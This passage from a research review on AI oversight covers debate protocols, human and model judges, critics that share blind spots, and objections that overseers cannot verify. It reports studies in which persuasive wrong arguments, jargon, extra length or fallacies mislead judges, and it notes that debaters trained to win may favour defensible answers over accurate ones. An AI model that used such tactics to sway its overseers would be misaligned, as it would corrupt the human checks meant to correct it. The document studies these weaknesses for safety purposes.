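If all ten steps are true and the prover can show it, the same estimates are too low, and the prover gains 0.1 in every debate. So an honest prover can gain from the estimator's unjustified doubts, but a dishonest one can't gain by obfuscating.

The gain of 0.1 is small because the conclusion needs all ten steps. The estimator can reject the whole argument by doubting each step only slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an argument to be *stable*, which means that small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. If each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, and ρ measures how fragile the argument is, then:

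chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

The chain of ten steps has a ρ of 10. An argument that most of twelve studies support a drug, when eight of them do, has a ρ of 4. Two of the eight would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear, so the estimator must give those eight an average chance of at least 25% of being wrong to reject the conclusion completely. The difference grows with the number of levels in the debate. With three levels, a useful training signal would take roughly 4³ = 64 debates for arguments like the drug example and 10³ = 1,000 for the chains, ignoring constant factors.

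So the method is least useful for arguments with many load-bearing premises. It may reject such an argument even when the argument is sound and the prover knows why. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer mistake, because an honest estimator can still beat a wrong argument that isn't stable.

The guarantee has other conditions:

- The honest prover must be able to answer all of the smaller claims correctly.
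- Each level must have few claims, because the estimator's work grows exponentially with their number.
- The guarantee covers average rewards during training, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular question.
- The final human judgments must be reliable. Debates that cope with systematic human errors are still an open problem.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved the result mathematically but didn't train any models with the method. A version of the paper dated July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability. Even if the method works, it produces a reward for training rather than a list of objections, so an overseer who needs to know what to fix still needs a critic that can find the flaw.

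### People and models as judges

Debate seems to help human judges somewhat. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge short debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, each with two possible answers. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, which isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. Hearing from a single AI advocate, which might be arguing for either answer, didn't help.

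Model judges had mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance.

A bad objection may persuade a model judge too easily. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) asked seven models multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. When a model answered correctly, they showed it an argument for a wrong answer and asked again. They told the model only that the argument supported another choice, not that anyone disagreed with its answer.

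| Model | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.5% |

The rate also varied by subject, from 20.9% in elementary mathematics to 80.8% in moral disputes. These figures are averaged over the models and include tests that told a model it had written the argument itself. The high rate in moral disputes weakens the case for using models to judge philosophical objections, where nobody can check the answer by calculation.

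The models that were hardest to mislead also tended to write the most persuasive wrong arguments. When Nikeghbal and colleagues selected the most effective argument for each question, GPT-5.1 had written 24% of them and Llama 3.1 8B only 4%. This matters for oversight plans in which a weaker model judges stronger ones, because the debaters may be the models best at misleading a judge that is itself the easiest to mislead.

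But the test was harsher than a debate, because the models couldn't reason before answering and nobody replied to the wrong argument. It also didn't test whether the models would change a wrong answer after a good argument, so a judge that never changed its answer would have scored perfectly despite being useless for weighing objections.

The choice of judge also depends on the subject. In Recchia and colleagues' 2026 tests, o3 was best at finding errors in medicine, science and code. Claude models did well on law, where o3-mini and GPT-4o did very poorly. Llama 3.3 70B was the weakest on several datasets. The researchers suggest having a model like Llama judge the work of a somewhat better one, and checking the judge's verdicts against the expert notes. They identified suitable pairs but didn't test whether the weaker models could supervise the stronger ones.

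### When the critic shares the author's blind spots

Developers often use the same model, or a close relative, to write an answer and to criticize it. Saunders and colleagues trained one model for both jobs so that the critic could detect any mistake that the writer could detect. But if the writer makes a mistake because it learned something false, the critic probably learned it too.

Suppose two critics each miss 40% of fatal flaws. If their misses are independent, only 16% of flaws get past both. If they miss exactly the same flaws, 40% still get through.

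Python650 shows that a model can miss its own errors. Recchia and colleagues asked GPT-4 to insert subtle bugs into working programs, then asked it in a separate prompt whether the programs worked. They chose 325 buggy programs that GPT-4 failed to recognize as flawed. Because they selected for these failures, the dataset doesn't show how often GPT-4 misses its own bugs or whether a different model would have caught them.

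*Who Flips?* offers a more direct comparison, with mixed results. On average, a model's own arguments for wrong answers misled it about as often (50.2%) as other models' arguments did (48.6%). GPT-5.1 was more vulnerable to its own arguments (21.3% versus 15.5%), possibly because it wrote unusually persuasive ones, while Llama 3.3 70B was more vulnerable to other models' arguments. These results don't show that models generally find their own bad reasoning especially convincing. However, all seven models were more likely to give up a correct answer when told that they had written the opposing argument, by an average of 7 percentage points and a maximum of 19.

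Using different models may reduce the problem. Carro and colleagues had groups of model judges discuss their answers. In groups of identical models, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. In mixed groups, this pattern reversed. But neither discussion nor voting significantly improved the groups' overall accuracy. AI reviewers from different companies also make many of the same criticisms, so using different models doesn't guarantee independent judgment.

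### Safety questions with no checkable answer

Many questions about AI safety have no answer that a person can look up or test in time. Cooper and colleagues give as examples how to govern AI, align it with human intentions, and prevent serious failures of cooperation between AI systems. They argue that AI systems may one day do most of the work on such questions, so it matters whether the systems learn to reason well about these questions before becoming dangerous in other ways.

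Training may push in the opposite direction, because it relies on tasks where feedback is plentiful and reliable. On the Conceptual Reasoning Index, Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the decision-theory questions right, and those questions have correct answers. On rating arguments, even the best models were well below the estimated ceiling. This difference fits the concern, but the two tests may simply differ in difficulty.

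The index's consistency checks work even when nobody knows the right answer. But when two of a model's opinions conflict, a check doesn't show which one to change, and a model could pass every check and still be wrong.

Criticism may also raise questions that are as hard as the original one. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan to deal with climate change. An objection to the plan may depend on a difficult economic question, whose answer may depend on how the climate will change. The overseer can assume the objection is true to see how much it would weaken the plan, but still can't tell whether it is true.

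Ranked objections could also reward the answer that is easiest to defend. Recchia and colleagues imagine a debate about the most likely next word in a document. A model may be very good at predicting this word from patterns it can't explain, but a debater trained to win might choose a less likely word that has a neat argument in its favor. The same could happen with a safety judgment based on experience with many similar cases, since a critic could call it unsupported and the author might be unable to explain it.

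### Flaws a person can't verify

Ranking an objection first doesn't help an overseer who can't tell whether it is right. In the invented example with thirty objections, suppose the overseer accepts half of the real objections and half of the false ones, so that *s* and *a* are both 0.5. They would catch a flaw at the top of the list half of the time, but they would also reject half of all sound plans after checking one false alarm, so their decision would not depend on whether the plan was sound.

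Experts can have this problem in their own field. Clinicians answering Adversarial MedQA questions could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes on each, but in 97 of the 319 cases neither of the two clinicians chose the official answer. The questions were unusually hard, and some official answers may have been wrong or followed American practice, while most of the clinicians were trained in Britain. An overseer would also face that uncertainty, and wouldn't have an answer key.

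The way a debater presents an argument can also sway a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one AI-written debate about who committed a minor crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical tactic such as jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy, or emphasis on the first facts the reader had seen. These tactics shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not its suspect was guilty. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the tactic changed at least one model's verdict, so ordinary uses of the same tactics might have less effect. The study was also too small to show which tactics worked.

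Critics can make verification easier by giving the overseer something definite to check. A programmer who doesn't understand a critic's explanation of a bug can still run the input that makes the program fail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check for mathematical claims, and saving debate for claims that depend on uncertain evidence. Objections to a policy or a moral argument are harder to turn into a test, and in those cases an overseer is most likely to need help judging which objection matters.
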